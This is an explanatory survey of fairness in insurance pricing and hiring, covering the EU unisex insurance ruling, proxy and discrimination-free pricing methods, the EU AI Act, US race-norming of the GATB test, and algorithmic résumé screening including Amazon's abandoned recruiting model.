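Directive 2004/113/EC is an EU law on equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services. Under Article 5(1), the use of sex as a factor must not lead to different premiums or benefits for individuals in contracts signed after December 21, 2007. Article 5(2) let governments permit proportionate differences where sex was a determining factor in the risk, provided that accurate, published and regularly updated statistics supported them. Under Article 5(3), the costs of pregnancy and maternity could never justify such differences.

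The political scientist Deborah Mabbett recounts in *What is the point of banning discrimination on grounds of sex* that the European Commission proposed a full ban in 2003 but then agreed to the exception as a compromise, letting insurers keep using sex if they published their statistics. By 2011 every member state allowed pricing by sex for at least one type of insurance.

The Belgian consumer organization Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's law, which used the exception for life insurance. EU law requires equal treatment only for people in comparable situations. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, doubted that men and women with different levels of risk were comparable.

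The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the exception in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). It held that a law's purpose determines whether two situations are comparable. The directive's purpose was to make premiums the same for both sexes, so it already treated men and women as comparable. But the exception had no end date, so governments could keep unequal prices indefinitely. The court found this incompatible with the equality guarantees in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and declared the exception, Article 5(2), invalid from December 21, 2012.

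This reasoning is narrow. The court did not find that sex fails to predict risk, nor did it forbid insurers to price by group averages. Its adviser, Juliane Kokott, had argued more broadly in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010) that people can no more influence their sex than their race, and that sex, unlike age, does not change naturally over a lifetime. Kokott thought it would be plainly wrong to base health premiums on skin color because of differing risks of skin cancer, and saw no reason to protect people less against sex discrimination. Life expectancy also depends heavily on work, diet, drugs and exercise. Insurers used sex as a proxy, or "substitute criterion", for these factors because it was easier to record.

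However, age and address are also rough substitutes for how someone lives or drives, so this point alone would rule out much of insurance pricing. Kokott's argument also depends on the claim that sex deserves the same special protection as race.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) set out what insurers may still do. A policy that renews automatically is not a new contract and can keep its old price. Insurers may collect customers' sex, use it to estimate the insurer's total costs, and aim advertising at men or women. They may also consider sex when interpreting medical tests, such as those for creatinine, which is normally higher in men. The ban does not cover occupational pensions or the use of age and disability.

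### Actuarial fairness and solidarity

A premium is actuarially fair if it equals the customer's expected claims. By this standard, charging a careful 20-year-old woman the same as a riskier 20-year-old man is unfair to her, because she pays part of his costs. Solidarity is the opposing principle that people should share costs even when their risks differ, so the subsidy from low-risk to high-risk customers is intentional. *'Equality' in insurance pricing* (2013), by Oxera, an economics consultancy that had also studied the ban for the insurance industry, describes a spectrum between the two. Most European car insurance is close to the actuarial end, while health insurance in many countries relies heavily on solidarity.

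The main economic argument against cross-subsidies is adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave the pool because they pay more than their risk warrants. Suppose that 1,000 women with expected claims of €300 and 1,000 men with expected claims of €500 all pay €400 for an optional policy. If 400 of the women drop it, average expected claims among the remaining customers rise to €425. The insurer then has to raise the premium, and more women may leave.

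How much the ban changes who buys which insurance depends on customers' alternatives. Drivers must have liability insurance, and under the EU-wide ban no insurer can offer women a discount for being women. But in Germany, some people can choose between private health insurers, which used to price by sex, and the public system, which never did. *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection* (2018) points out that the ban made private insurance relatively more attractive to women and less attractive to men. Since women use more health care on average, this gives the costlier group a reason to join private insurance. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, cite several economists who think the general threat of adverse selection is exaggerated. After the ban, Oxera found that insurers still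 offered car insurance, life insurance and annuities to men and women of all ages.

Another argument for risk-based prices is that they encourage people to be careful. A driver can lower a premium based on mileage by driving less, but a surcharge for being male gives him no reason to drive more carefully. The argument therefore supports pricing by behavior more than pricing by sex. The public seems to make a similar distinction. In a survey in five European countries that Aseervatham and colleagues describe, people generally accepted that premiums should vary with risk, but sex and age were the least accepted reasons.

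### What happened to premiums

Oxera collected quotes from price comparison websites in early and late December 2012, just before and after the ban, for one fairly typical customer of each kind. Most of the new prices fell between the old prices for men and women. Young women's car insurance premiums rose in all three countries shown (Germany, Italy and the UK). Young men's premiums also rose in Italy, but in the UK they fell by more than young women's rose.

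Uswitch (2013), a British price comparison service, found from quotes for over 20,000 drivers that car insurance premiums rose by 8% for women and fell by 6% for men. The difference between them shrank from 14% to 2%. Women aged 17 and 18 faced increases of 50%.

Life insurance prices moved mostly toward the old male price because most customers were men, so women's premiums rose by much more than men's fell. In the UK the new price was slightly higher than even the old male price, which averaging the two old prices cannot explain. Oxera suggests that other costs, such as interest rates, may have changed in the same weeks.

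All these figures compare quotes over a short period, and none uses a market where insurers still priced by sex as a control. They show a clear immediate shift against young women drivers, but they cannot show whether the ban raised prices overall or whether the gap between men and women later reopened. Oxera expected insurers to look for other ways to identify careful drivers, particularly telematics devices. If young men continued to drive less safely, they would again pay more on average under telematics pricing, though a careful young man could avoid the higher price.

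### Why deleting sex does not remove it

Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of small and large cars. Women drive 80% of the small cars and 20% of the large ones. The table gives invented expected costs per driver and two prices set without using the individual driver's sex.

| Car | Cost, women | Cost, men | Price from a model without sex | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | €300 | €400 | €320 | €350 |
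| Large | €500 | €700 | €660 | €600 |

A model trained without data on drivers' sex predicts the average cost for each type of car. For large cars this is 0.2 × €500 + 0.8 × €700 = €660. An insurer using the model therefore charges €340 more for a large car than for a small one, although a large car adds only €200 to a woman's expected cost and €300 to a man's. The rest of the difference arises because drivers of large cars are more likely to be men. A woman with a large car pays €160 more than her expected cost, mostly because men drive 80% of large cars.

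Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, express this in a formula. Let *μ*(*x*, *d*) be the expected cost of a customer with permitted characteristics *x* and protected attribute *d*. The price from a model without *d* is

*μ*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *μ*(*x*, *d*) P(*d* | *x*).

The last term is the chance that a customer with characteristics *x* belongs to group *d*. The insurer never calculates this probability, but the fitted model behaves as if the insurer had.

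Aseervatham and colleagues estimated the size of this effect using about 37,000 car policies that a German insurer held in 2011, before the ban. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than women with the same recorded characteristics. Between ages 26 and 65 there was little difference, and women in their early seventies paid €37 more than comparable men. The researchers then predicted premiums without using sex, and compared them with predictions that also prevented other variables from acting as proxies for sex. The two sets of predictions were almost identical for middle-aged drivers but differed for young and old drivers, most of all for young women. Engine power was a fairly good predictor of sex among drivers aged 21 to 25, since men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts and women's averaged 59.

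These prices were simulated with a fairly simple formula and are not what the insurer charged after the ban. The researchers note that an insurer can easily strengthen the proxy effect by letting the weight of engine power or mileage vary with age.

More flexible models find such combinations automatically. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, removed sex from models fitted to 100,000 car policies. The average predicted cost was higher for men when the models included sex, but higher for women when they did not. The researchers attribute this reversal to proxies, mainly age. Part of it may have a simpler cause. Women in the data may have had riskier characteristics than men overall but lower risk than men with the same characteristics, which a model without sex cannot directly account for. Leaving out sex also made prices less stable in a method that combines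 many decision trees, so small differences between customers could produce large jumps in premium.

The Commission's guidelines allow factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". So car insurers may charge more for a powerful engine, but they may not base prices on the driver's height or body weight. The guidelines give no way to calculate how much of a factor's weight is legitimate. In the example, car size is a true risk factor, but its €340 weight is larger than its effect within either sex.

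### The discrimination-free price

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, propose a way to remove the part that comes from guessing sex. The insurer first fits a model that includes sex. It then calculates what each customer would cost as a woman and as a man, and averages the two using the same weights for everyone:

*μ*\*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *μ*(*x*, *d*) P\*(*d*).

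P\*(*d*) is usually the share of each sex among all customers. In the example, half are women and half are men, which gives prices of €350 for small cars and €600 for large ones. The difference between large and small cars falls to €250, the average of the differences for women and for men.

Pope and Sydnor (2011) had already proposed these two steps for regression models in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. They estimate every weight with the banned variable included, then average that variable out of the predictions. Lindholm and colleagues added general definitions of direct and indirect discrimination that apply to any pricing model.

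With the new prices, the insurer's average income falls to €475 per driver, which does not cover average claims of €490. The shortfall arises because being male adds €200 to the cost of a large car but only €100 to that of a small one, and men mostly drive large cars. If being male added the same amount to both, income would still match claims. The insurer can multiply both prices by 490/475, which gives about €361 and €619. It can instead choose different weights, as *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) mentions. Weights of 40% for women and 60% for men give prices of €360 and €620, which bring in exactly €490 on average.

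An insurer needs to know customers' sex to fit the first model, but does not need a new customer's sex to quote a price. According to Boonen and colleagues, many European insurers stopped collecting this information after the ban, even though the guidelines allow them to keep it. Ethnicity is harder to handle because insurers usually have to estimate it. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method to insurers that have only a privacy-protected version of the attribute.

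### Objections to the discrimination-free price

Removing proxies does not make men's and women's average premiums equal, so it will not satisfy people who object to that difference. With prices of €360 for small cars and €620 for large ones, women pay €412 on average and men €568, because men drive more large cars. Women pay more than the €388 average under the model without sex, because inferring sex from proxies lowered their premiums overall.

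Lindholm and colleagues reply that equal averages are often the wrong goal. They construct a case in which sex does not help predict claims once the insurer knows the permitted characteristics, so the ordinary price contains no proxy discrimination. That price still violates statistical parity (the same distribution of prices for both sexes) and two other common criteria that compare prices and claims across groups. Under statistical parity, an insurer whose male customers happen to have larger cars could not charge freely for car size, while a competitor with a different mix of customers could. This is a good reason not to use statistical parity as a test for proxies, but it does not show that society must accept the remaining price difference between the sexes, which is a question about solidarity.

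The method also depends on what causes the claims. Averaging over sex isolates the effect of car size only if sex is the main factor distorting the relationship between car size and claims. If large cars cost more to insure because their owners drive farther, part of the €250 is a charge for mileage. And if sex influences which car people buy, someone has to decide whether that influence is a legitimate reason for men to pay more. Under the discrimination-free price, men can still pay more for this reason. Other researchers divide the influence of sex into causal paths and remove only those they consider unfair, which requires agreement on what the paths are and which ones are unfair.

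Competition can undo the method if insurers adopt it voluntarily. Suppose one insurer charges €361 and €619 while a rival charges €320 and €660. Owners of small cars go to the rival, whose premiums just cover their costs, while the first insurer attracts owners of large cars and loses €41 on each. Aseervatham and colleagues also expected insurers simply to drop sex from their pricing, because the resulting prices predict claims better. A regulator could require every insurer to use discrimination-free prices, but it would also need to monitor final premiums, because an insurer could start from €360 and €620 and then bring back the proxy effect by adding a larger profit margin for large cars.

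### Newer pricing methods

Recent work mostly tries to describe or manage these conflicts rather than find one correct price. Boonen and colleagues combine several models and search for the mixtures that best meet four aims: accurate prediction of claims, equal average premiums for each sex, similar premiums for similar customers, and premiums that would not change if the customer's sex were different. They narrow these to the mixtures where no aim can improve without worsening another, then choose the one closest to an ideal score on all four. They report a better balance than any single model achieved, but the result depends on how they weight the aims when choosing, and they leave out competition between insurers.

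Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, separate three decisions: which customers to put in the same price class, how to average their costs, and how much money to move between classes. They prove that if the mix of protected groups must be more similar across classes than a certain threshold, some customers' prices must differ from their expected costs.

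In the car example, charging everyone their expected cost takes four classes, each containing only one sex. Grouping men and women by type of car gives premiums of €320 for small cars and €660 for large ones, and a typical premium is then €63 away from the customer's expected cost (the square root of the average squared difference). Moving €40 per driver from large to small cars gives the discrimination-free prices of €360 and €620 and raises that distance to €75. A single price of €490 makes men and women pay the same but raises the distance to €181. Removing the proxy effect here reduces accuracy much less than removing the whole difference between the sexes.

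Hansen and colleagues also point out that an insurer's customers may differ from the population a regulator cares about. An insurer with mostly male customers would give men more weight in the discrimination-free price than a regulator using all the country's drivers would, so the choice of population can change the premiums.

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, define discrimination as sensitivity. Let *ρ* be the rule that turns a distribution of possible losses into a premium. They require that a tiny proportional change in the protected attribute *D* leave the premium unchanged:

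lim<sub>*ε*→0</sub> [*ρ*(loss with *D*(1 + *ε*)) − *ρ*(loss with *D*)] / *ε* = 0.

A proportional change in a categorical attribute such as sex has no meaning, so the method replaces the categories with a smooth approximation. It then looks for the smallest adjustment to the probabilities in the insurer's model that meets the requirement. With several protected attributes, a solution may not exist. If there is none, the method finds one adjustment for each attribute and combines them.

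They also require expected losses to stay the same for customers with the same permitted characteristics, to avoid cross-subsidies. If an insurer charged exactly the expected cost, the prices in the example would therefore stay at €320 and €660. The method can change only premiums that depend on more than the average loss, such as those that include a margin for very large claims. It removes less than the discrimination-free price does, and anyone who regards the €340 difference as proxy discrimination would find it insufficient.

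### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties for some of these models but does not prescribe a fair price. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car insurance. The Act also covers AI systems that employers use to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, and systems that influence promotion, dismissal or the monitoring of workers.

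Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Life and health insurers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using one in the workplace. The Act sets no limit on differences in premiums or selection rates, so the unisex rule and the EU's employment discrimination laws still determine which differences are unlawful. The Act allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias.

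The duties for these insurance and hiring systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them to December 2, 2027.

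## The US employment test scored within racial groups

In the 1980s, US government job offices openly used race when they ranked job seekers. They scored each applicant's test relative to others of the same racial or ethnic group. The offices wanted to use a test with large group differences in average scores without shutting out Black and Hispanic applicants. A committee of scientists defended the practice in 1989, and Congress banned it in 1991.

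### A national test for job seekers

The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supports state offices that refer job seekers to employers. Its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) measures cognitive, perceptual and motor skills. Gottfredson's critique of within-group scoring, *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), says the offices made little use of the test until around 1980, when research convinced the Service that scores predicted performance in virtually all jobs.

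Under the new system, an office gave each applicant five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. When an employer reported a vacancy, staff looked for applicants with the required experience and worked down from the highest score, with some priority for veterans. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the system in *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989). The book's chapter *The VG-GATB Program* reports that 40 states had introduced the system in at least one office.

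Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. Another National Academies chapter, *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, calculates what would happen if offices ranked people by raw score. If the group averages differed by 0.9 standard deviations, an office that referred 20% of majority applicants would refer only 4% of minority applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.2, far below the four-fifths threshold.

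### Two applicants with the same raw score

To avoid this, the Service introduced within-group scoring, which critics called race-norming. Staff converted raw scores into percentiles using separate tables for Black applicants, Hispanic applicants, and everyone else, mainly white and Asian applicants.

According to Gottfredson, the tables converted a raw score of 300 for a skilled job to a percentile of 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for a white applicant.

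If scores follow a bell curve, the percentile of a raw score *x* in group *g* is

100 × Φ((*x* − *m*<sub>*g*</sub>)/*s*<sub>*g*</sub>),

where *m*<sub>*g*</sub> and *s*<sub>*g*</sub> are the group's mean and standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Invented means of 260 for Black applicants and 315 for white applicants, with a standard deviation of 50 in both groups, reproduce the percentiles of 79 and 38. The white applicant would then need a raw score of 355 to rank level with the Black applicant who scored 300.

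Employers received the percentiles but not an applicant's group or the size of the adjustment, so they could easily assume that two applicants with a percentile of 70 had done equally well. Applicants did not know about the separate tables either, which the National Academies committee called "deceptive". The tables also came from samples of people who already had jobs, whose scores could differ from those of applicants.

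### The Justice Department's challenge

In November 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, who headed the Justice Department's civil rights division, told the Service that within-group scoring was illegal. According to the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, Reynolds read the Supreme Court's decisions as allowing racial preferences only as a last resort, to remedy persistent and egregious discrimination by a specific employer. The job offices applied these preferences for every employer, including those that had never discriminated.

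The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law replied that the Court had also allowed employers to adopt race-conscious plans voluntarily. In one case, an appeals court had approved adding 250 points to every minority candidate's score on a promotion exam. But evidence in that case indicated that the exam underpredicted minority candidates' performance, so it was a weak precedent for a test without that fault. The Employment Service's scoring was also harder to defend as an affirmative action plan because the Service was not the employer.

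The Justice Department threatened to sue, and the Service agreed not to expand the system until the council's committee had examined it. Some employers told the committee the challenge shocked them, because they had understood the system would protect them from discrimination claims.

### How well the test predicted performance

Testing researchers measure a test's validity by the correlation between its scores and job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A validity of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. The Service's reports tended to put the GATB's validity at 0.5 or more. The National Academies' *GATB Validities* estimated an average of about 0.3 across 755 studies, with about 90% of jobs between 0.2 and 0.4.

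Part of the difference came from newer data. The average correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.21 in the later ones for the cognitive part of the test, and from 0.25 to 0.13 for the motor part. The committee could not explain the decline.

The other part came from statistical corrections. Supervisors' ratings are inconsistent, which lowers the observed correlation, so researchers divide it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. The Service's researcher, John Hunter, assumed a reliability of 0.6, while the committee assumed 0.8. Hunter also corrected for range restriction, which lowers the correlation because workers already in a job usually have a narrower range of scores than applicants. He treated the whole US workforce as applicants for every job, which raised modest correlations by 25%. The committee found that assumption implausible and, without data on real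 applicants, made no correction for range restriction. The committee's method raises the 0.22 observed in recent studies to 0.25, and Hunter's raises it to 0.36.

Because the test has a validity of 0.3, a low score is weak evidence of how well an individual will do the job. An applicant at the 16th percentile has a 38% chance of being an above-average worker, compared with 62% for an applicant at the 84th.

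In the National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, the committee then analyzed 72 studies, each with at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers, to check whether the same score meant the same thing for both groups. The average correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.12 for Black workers and 0.19 for nonminority workers, so the test predicted performance less well for Black workers. But a single prediction formula for both groups was somewhat more likely to overestimate Black workers' performance than to underestimate it, especially at high scores.

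This conclusion depends on supervisors' ratings, which could be a biased measure of performance. In a review the committee cites, white supervisors rated the average white worker above 64% of Black workers, while Black supervisors rated the average Black worker above 67% of white workers. Another review found racial differences of about the same size in objective measures of performance, so biased ratings probably do not explain the whole difference.

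### Why capable minority workers lose out

The committee's case for adjusting scores holds even if the test is unbiased. Suppose the test has a validity of 0.3, Black applicants score one standard deviation lower on average, and the same score predicts the same performance in both groups. Their average performance would then be only 0.3 standard deviations lower.

Now consider Black and white workers who perform equally well, at exactly the white average. The white workers' average test score is also the white average. The Black workers perform 0.3 standard deviations better than the average for their group, so the test places them 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 above their group's average score. That is still 0.91 below the white workers who perform just as well. In general, if the groups' average scores differ by *m* and the validity is *r*, the scores of equally good workers differ by

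(1 − *r*²)*m*.

If an office refers the top 20% of white applicants by raw score and applies the same cut-off to everyone, it refers about 19% of these white workers and 3% of the equally good Black workers (assuming bell curves). The difference disappears only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups have the same average score.

The National Academies committee illustrated the problem with data on 136 carpenters, using arbitrary cut-offs for the test and for good performance.

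| Performance | White: failed test | White: passed test | Black: failed test | Black: passed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

Among carpenters who passed, 13% of the white workers and 38% of the Black workers performed poorly. By that comparison, the test favored Black carpenters. But 15% of the good white carpenters and 50% of the good Black carpenters failed, so the test also disadvantaged capable Black workers. The 15% and 50% are false negative rates because the predicted outcome is good performance, whereas the corresponding rates in the invented hiring example are false positive rates.

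### Definitions of fair selection

Testing researchers had been debating these comparisons since the 1960s. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) matches the researchers' definitions of fairness to those in machine learning. The table applies four of the researchers' definitions to the example above, where validity is 0.3 and average performance differs between groups by 0.3 standard deviations. The third column gives the difference in average test scores that each definition requires.

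| Definition | Requirement | Difference in test scores | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary (1968) | The same score predicts the same performance in every group | 1 | Calibration within groups |
| Thorndike (1971) | Each group's selection rate is proportional to its share of capable people | 0.3 | None in common use |
| Darlington (1971), third definition | People who perform equally well have the same average score, whatever their group | 0.09 | Equal error rates |
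| Darlington (1971), fourth definition | Scores are unrelated to group | 0 | Equal selection rates (demographic parity) |

Cleary's definition divides the difference in performance between groups by the test's validity, Thorndike's leaves the difference unchanged, and Darlington's third definition multiplies it by the validity. Darlington expressed them all as correlations and proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is unrelated to group. The impossibility results of 2016 and 2017 have similar exceptions.

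Cleary worked for the company that produces the SAT, a college entrance exam. She studied whether SAT scores predicted grades equally well for Black and white students at three colleges, and found little evidence of bias. Thorndike objected that colleges or employers could use a test that passed Cleary's check and still select too few people from the lower-scoring group. He therefore judged how an institution used a test, and was willing to set different cut-offs for different groups. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed the requirement that machine-learning researchers now call equal opportunity.

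Research on these definitions largely stopped after 1976. Several researchers had concluded that each definition reflected a different set of values and that there was no statistical basis for choosing between them. In 2001 Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing".

### What the adjustment cost employers

Within-group scoring satisfies Darlington's fourth definition. The National Academies committee also considered performance-based scoring, which adds (1 − *r*²)*m* to each minority applicant's score and satisfies his third. At the GATB's validity, the two methods differ little. If an office referred 20% of majority applicants, it would refer 20% of minority applicants under within-group scoring and 19% under performance-based scoring.

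The committee estimated how much adjusting the scores would reduce the performance of those hired, using the 72 studies with separate results by race, where validity was about 0.2. Either adjustment lowered the correlation between scores and performance among all applicants from 0.22 to 0.20. If an employer hires the top fifth of applicants, those hired perform on average roughly 0.31 standard deviations above the applicants' average when raw scores are used and 0.28 when within-group scores are used. The loss is greater when employers can be very selective and the test overestimates Black workers' performance. Under the committee's assumptions for that case, within-group scoring lowered the correlation from 0.23 to 0.18. For an employer who hires one applicant in 20, the gain over the applicants' average would fall from about 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations.

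The committee judged that ranking by raw score would harm minority applicants "out of all proportion" to the gains in performance, and recommended that the Service keep adjusting scores. It also suggested, as a compromise, that offices refer everyone who qualified by either raw or adjusted score. In its example, an employer who asked for four candidates would get six. No white applicant would lose a referral, but each would face more competition for the job.

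To avoid misleading employers, the committee proposed reporting both each applicant's percentile within their racial group, with the group named, and their chance of performing better than average. A Black applicant at the 84th percentile among Black applicants and a white applicant at the 50th among white applicants would each have a 50% chance of performing better than average.

### Objections and replies

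Gottfredson argues that the committee presented a political choice as a scientific one. Prediction errors hurt low scorers of every race, but the adjustment helped all Black and Hispanic applicants and no low-scoring white applicants. It most helped Black and Hispanic applicants who already had high scores, because offices worked from the top of the list. The committee justified the policy by pointing to capable people rejected for low scores, but those people often remained too far down the list to benefit.

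The committee had acknowledged that the errors depended on scores and not on race. It defended the adjustment by arguing that a test's shortcomings should not do the most harm to groups already burdened by discrimination. That is a moral argument, so Gottfredson is right that the statistics alone do not require an adjustment, but they do not require ranking by raw score either. Choosing it means judging that a small gain in predicted performance matters more than giving equally capable people similar chances.

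Gottfredson also objects to dividing workers into good and poor, because among workers classed as good, white workers tended to outperform Black workers, and because the error rates change with the cut-offs. This is a fair criticism of the carpenter table, but it does not affect the formula (1 − *r*²)*m*, which compares people at exactly the same level of performance.

Critics also complained that the committee had underestimated the test's validity and so exaggerated the adjustment needed. But the adjustment is not very sensitive to validity. It would remove 91% of the difference in average scores if the validity were 0.3, and 75% if it were 0.5.

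Other critics thought the policy could harm the people it favored. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991) objected that the policy attributed low scores to race instead of poor education and limited opportunities. The committee foresaw that some applicants might claim minority status at the job office but not at work.

### The ban

Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole decided to suspend the test altogether. Reason magazine argued that this discarded a useful test, because researchers had repeatedly found it valid and the dispute was about how offices scored it.

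According to Gottfredson, the committee's idea of fairness had meanwhile appeared in the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. When that passage became public, the sponsors of the next bill, who were already fighting claims that their bill would lead to quotas, accepted a ban on adjusted scores.

Section 106 of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (U.S. Congress, 1991) bans employers from altering the results of employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin when they select or refer applicants. The ban includes adjusting scores and using different cut-offs (Wisconsin Attorney General, 1992). It rules out within-group and performance-based scoring, and probably the committee's compromise, which also relied on adjusted scores.

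The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so employers must still justify a test with unequal results, but they may not equalize the results by adjusting scores. The Wisconsin Attorney General concluded that Congress had not meant to ban "expanded certification". Under this practice, a state agency adds candidates from underrepresented groups to the list it sends to a hiring manager, but does not change anyone's score.

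### Validity and diversity since the ban

Since the ban, employers who want accurate predictions and more equal selection rates have had to use different tests or combine several. For decades this seemed likely to make predictions less accurate, because researchers regarded cognitive tests as the best general predictor of job performance, and these tests have some of the largest racial differences in scores.

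Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that most selection methods predict performance considerably less well than researchers had thought. They argued that earlier reviews corrected too much for range restriction, a criticism the committee had made of Hunter in 1989. Many validity studies test people already in the job, whom employers hired using other methods. If those methods are only weakly related to the test, hiring narrows the range of test scores very little, so a large correction is unjustified.

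Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimated validity of cognitive tests from 0.51 to 0.31, almost the same as the committee's figure for the GATB. Their highest estimate, 0.42, was for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers by set rules. They estimated that white applicants scored higher than Black applicants by an average of 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive tests and 0.23 in structured interviews. Given these differences, an employer that selected the top 20% of white applicants would select about 5% of Black applicants with the cognitive test and 14% with the interview. Switching from the test to the interview would raise the impact ratio from 0.26 to 0.71, which is still below four-fifths, and would also predict performance better.

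*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes the case against correcting these studies. The disagreement is partly about how employers chose the workers. If employers relied on education or other qualifications closely related to cognitive ability, they may have screened out many low scorers without using the test, and the uncorrected correlation would be too low. Other critics object that the new estimate for cognitive tests does not account for differences in job complexity.

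In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett and colleagues consider what the revised estimates mean for employers who want to balance validity and diversity. Even if the critics are right about cognitive tests, structured interview scores differ much less by race, and an employer can give them more weight without changing anyone's score because of race.

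## Résumé screening by learned models and language models

Interviews take staff time, so employers usually decide from résumés whom to invite. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) reports that 94% of employers in a 2021 survey in the United States, Britain and Germany used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates. Some tools learn from past applications and can repeat old preferences. Others are general language models that read the résumé as text, and language models have shown bias both for and against the same groups.

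### Amazon's abandoned model

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs that read applicants' résumés and gave each candidate one to five stars. Reuters made the project public in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a report based on five people familiar with it. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), the models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon knew that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

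Amazon's recruiting model marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", according to the Reuters passages in Super Punch's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). These words partly revealed an applicant's sex, much as engine power partly revealed the sex of young German drivers.

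Amazon edited the programs to treat the women-related terms as neutral, but it could not rule out their using other substitutes for gender. It had abandoned the tool by early 2017, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) also attributes the decision to results that were almost random. If so, Amazon had no gain in accuracy to weigh against the bias.

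### Outcomes the employer never sees

An employer learns how well applicants do only if it interviews or hires them, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. If recruiters have rarely interviewed theater graduates, the company's records contain little evidence about them. A model trained on those records may give theater graduates low scores for that reason, and the company then never collects the evidence that could correct the scores.

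Some developers avoid the gap by training the model to predict whether a recruiter would grant an interview, since every applicant has that label. Others assume the employer would not have hired anyone it did not interview. Li and colleagues reject both methods because both treat the recruiter's decision as a measure of the applicant's quality, which is a form of label bias. They cite research showing that such models tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

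Li and colleagues trained their own models only on applicants whom the firm had interviewed. This keeps the recruiters' rejections out of the labels, but it adds no information about the rejected applicants. Li and colleagues therefore also tested a rule designed to select unfamiliar applicants.

### Three rules for choosing whom to interview

The data come from a Fortune 500 company that received 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. About 58% of applicants were Asian, 29% White and 13% Black or Hispanic, but Black and Hispanic applicants made up less than 5% of hires. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés. The company hired about 10% of the people it interviewed, a share the researchers call the hiring yield.

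The rules all start from a model trained on applications from 2016 and 2017, which predicts the chance that the company would hire an applicant if it interviewed them:

- The fixed rule ranks later applicants by this prediction and never retrains the model.
- The updated rule also ranks by predicted chance, but it regularly adds the outcomes of the people it selects and retrains the model.
- The bonus rule updates in the same way and gives extra points to applicants about whom the model is uncertain.

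Let *x* be the list of an applicant's characteristics, in numbers. The bonus rule's score is

Ê[*Y* | *x*] + 1.96 × √((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ *V*<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − *x̄*)).

The first term is the predicted chance of being hired. The second is the bonus, which grows as the applicant's characteristics depart from the average, *x̄*. The matrix *V* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*x*<sub>*j*</sub> − *x̄*)(*x*<sub>*j*</sub> − *x̄*)ᵀ adds up the variation among people in the training data, so an unusual characteristic adds more to the bonus if the data contain few examples of it. The weight of 1.96 makes the score the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so the rule ranks applicants by their highest plausible chance of being hired.

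Suppose, with invented figures, that the model considers only whether an applicant has a theater degree, and that 100 of 2,500 past interviewees had one. The bonus is then 0.19 for a theater graduate and 0.01 for anyone else. If the model predicts that the company would hire 8% of theater graduates and 12% of the others, their scores are 0.27 and 0.13, so the theater graduates get the interviews. If the company interviews 900 more theater graduates and still hires only 8% of them, their bonus falls to 0.05. The scores are then 0.13 for theater graduates and 0.14 for the others, so the other applicants get the interviews.

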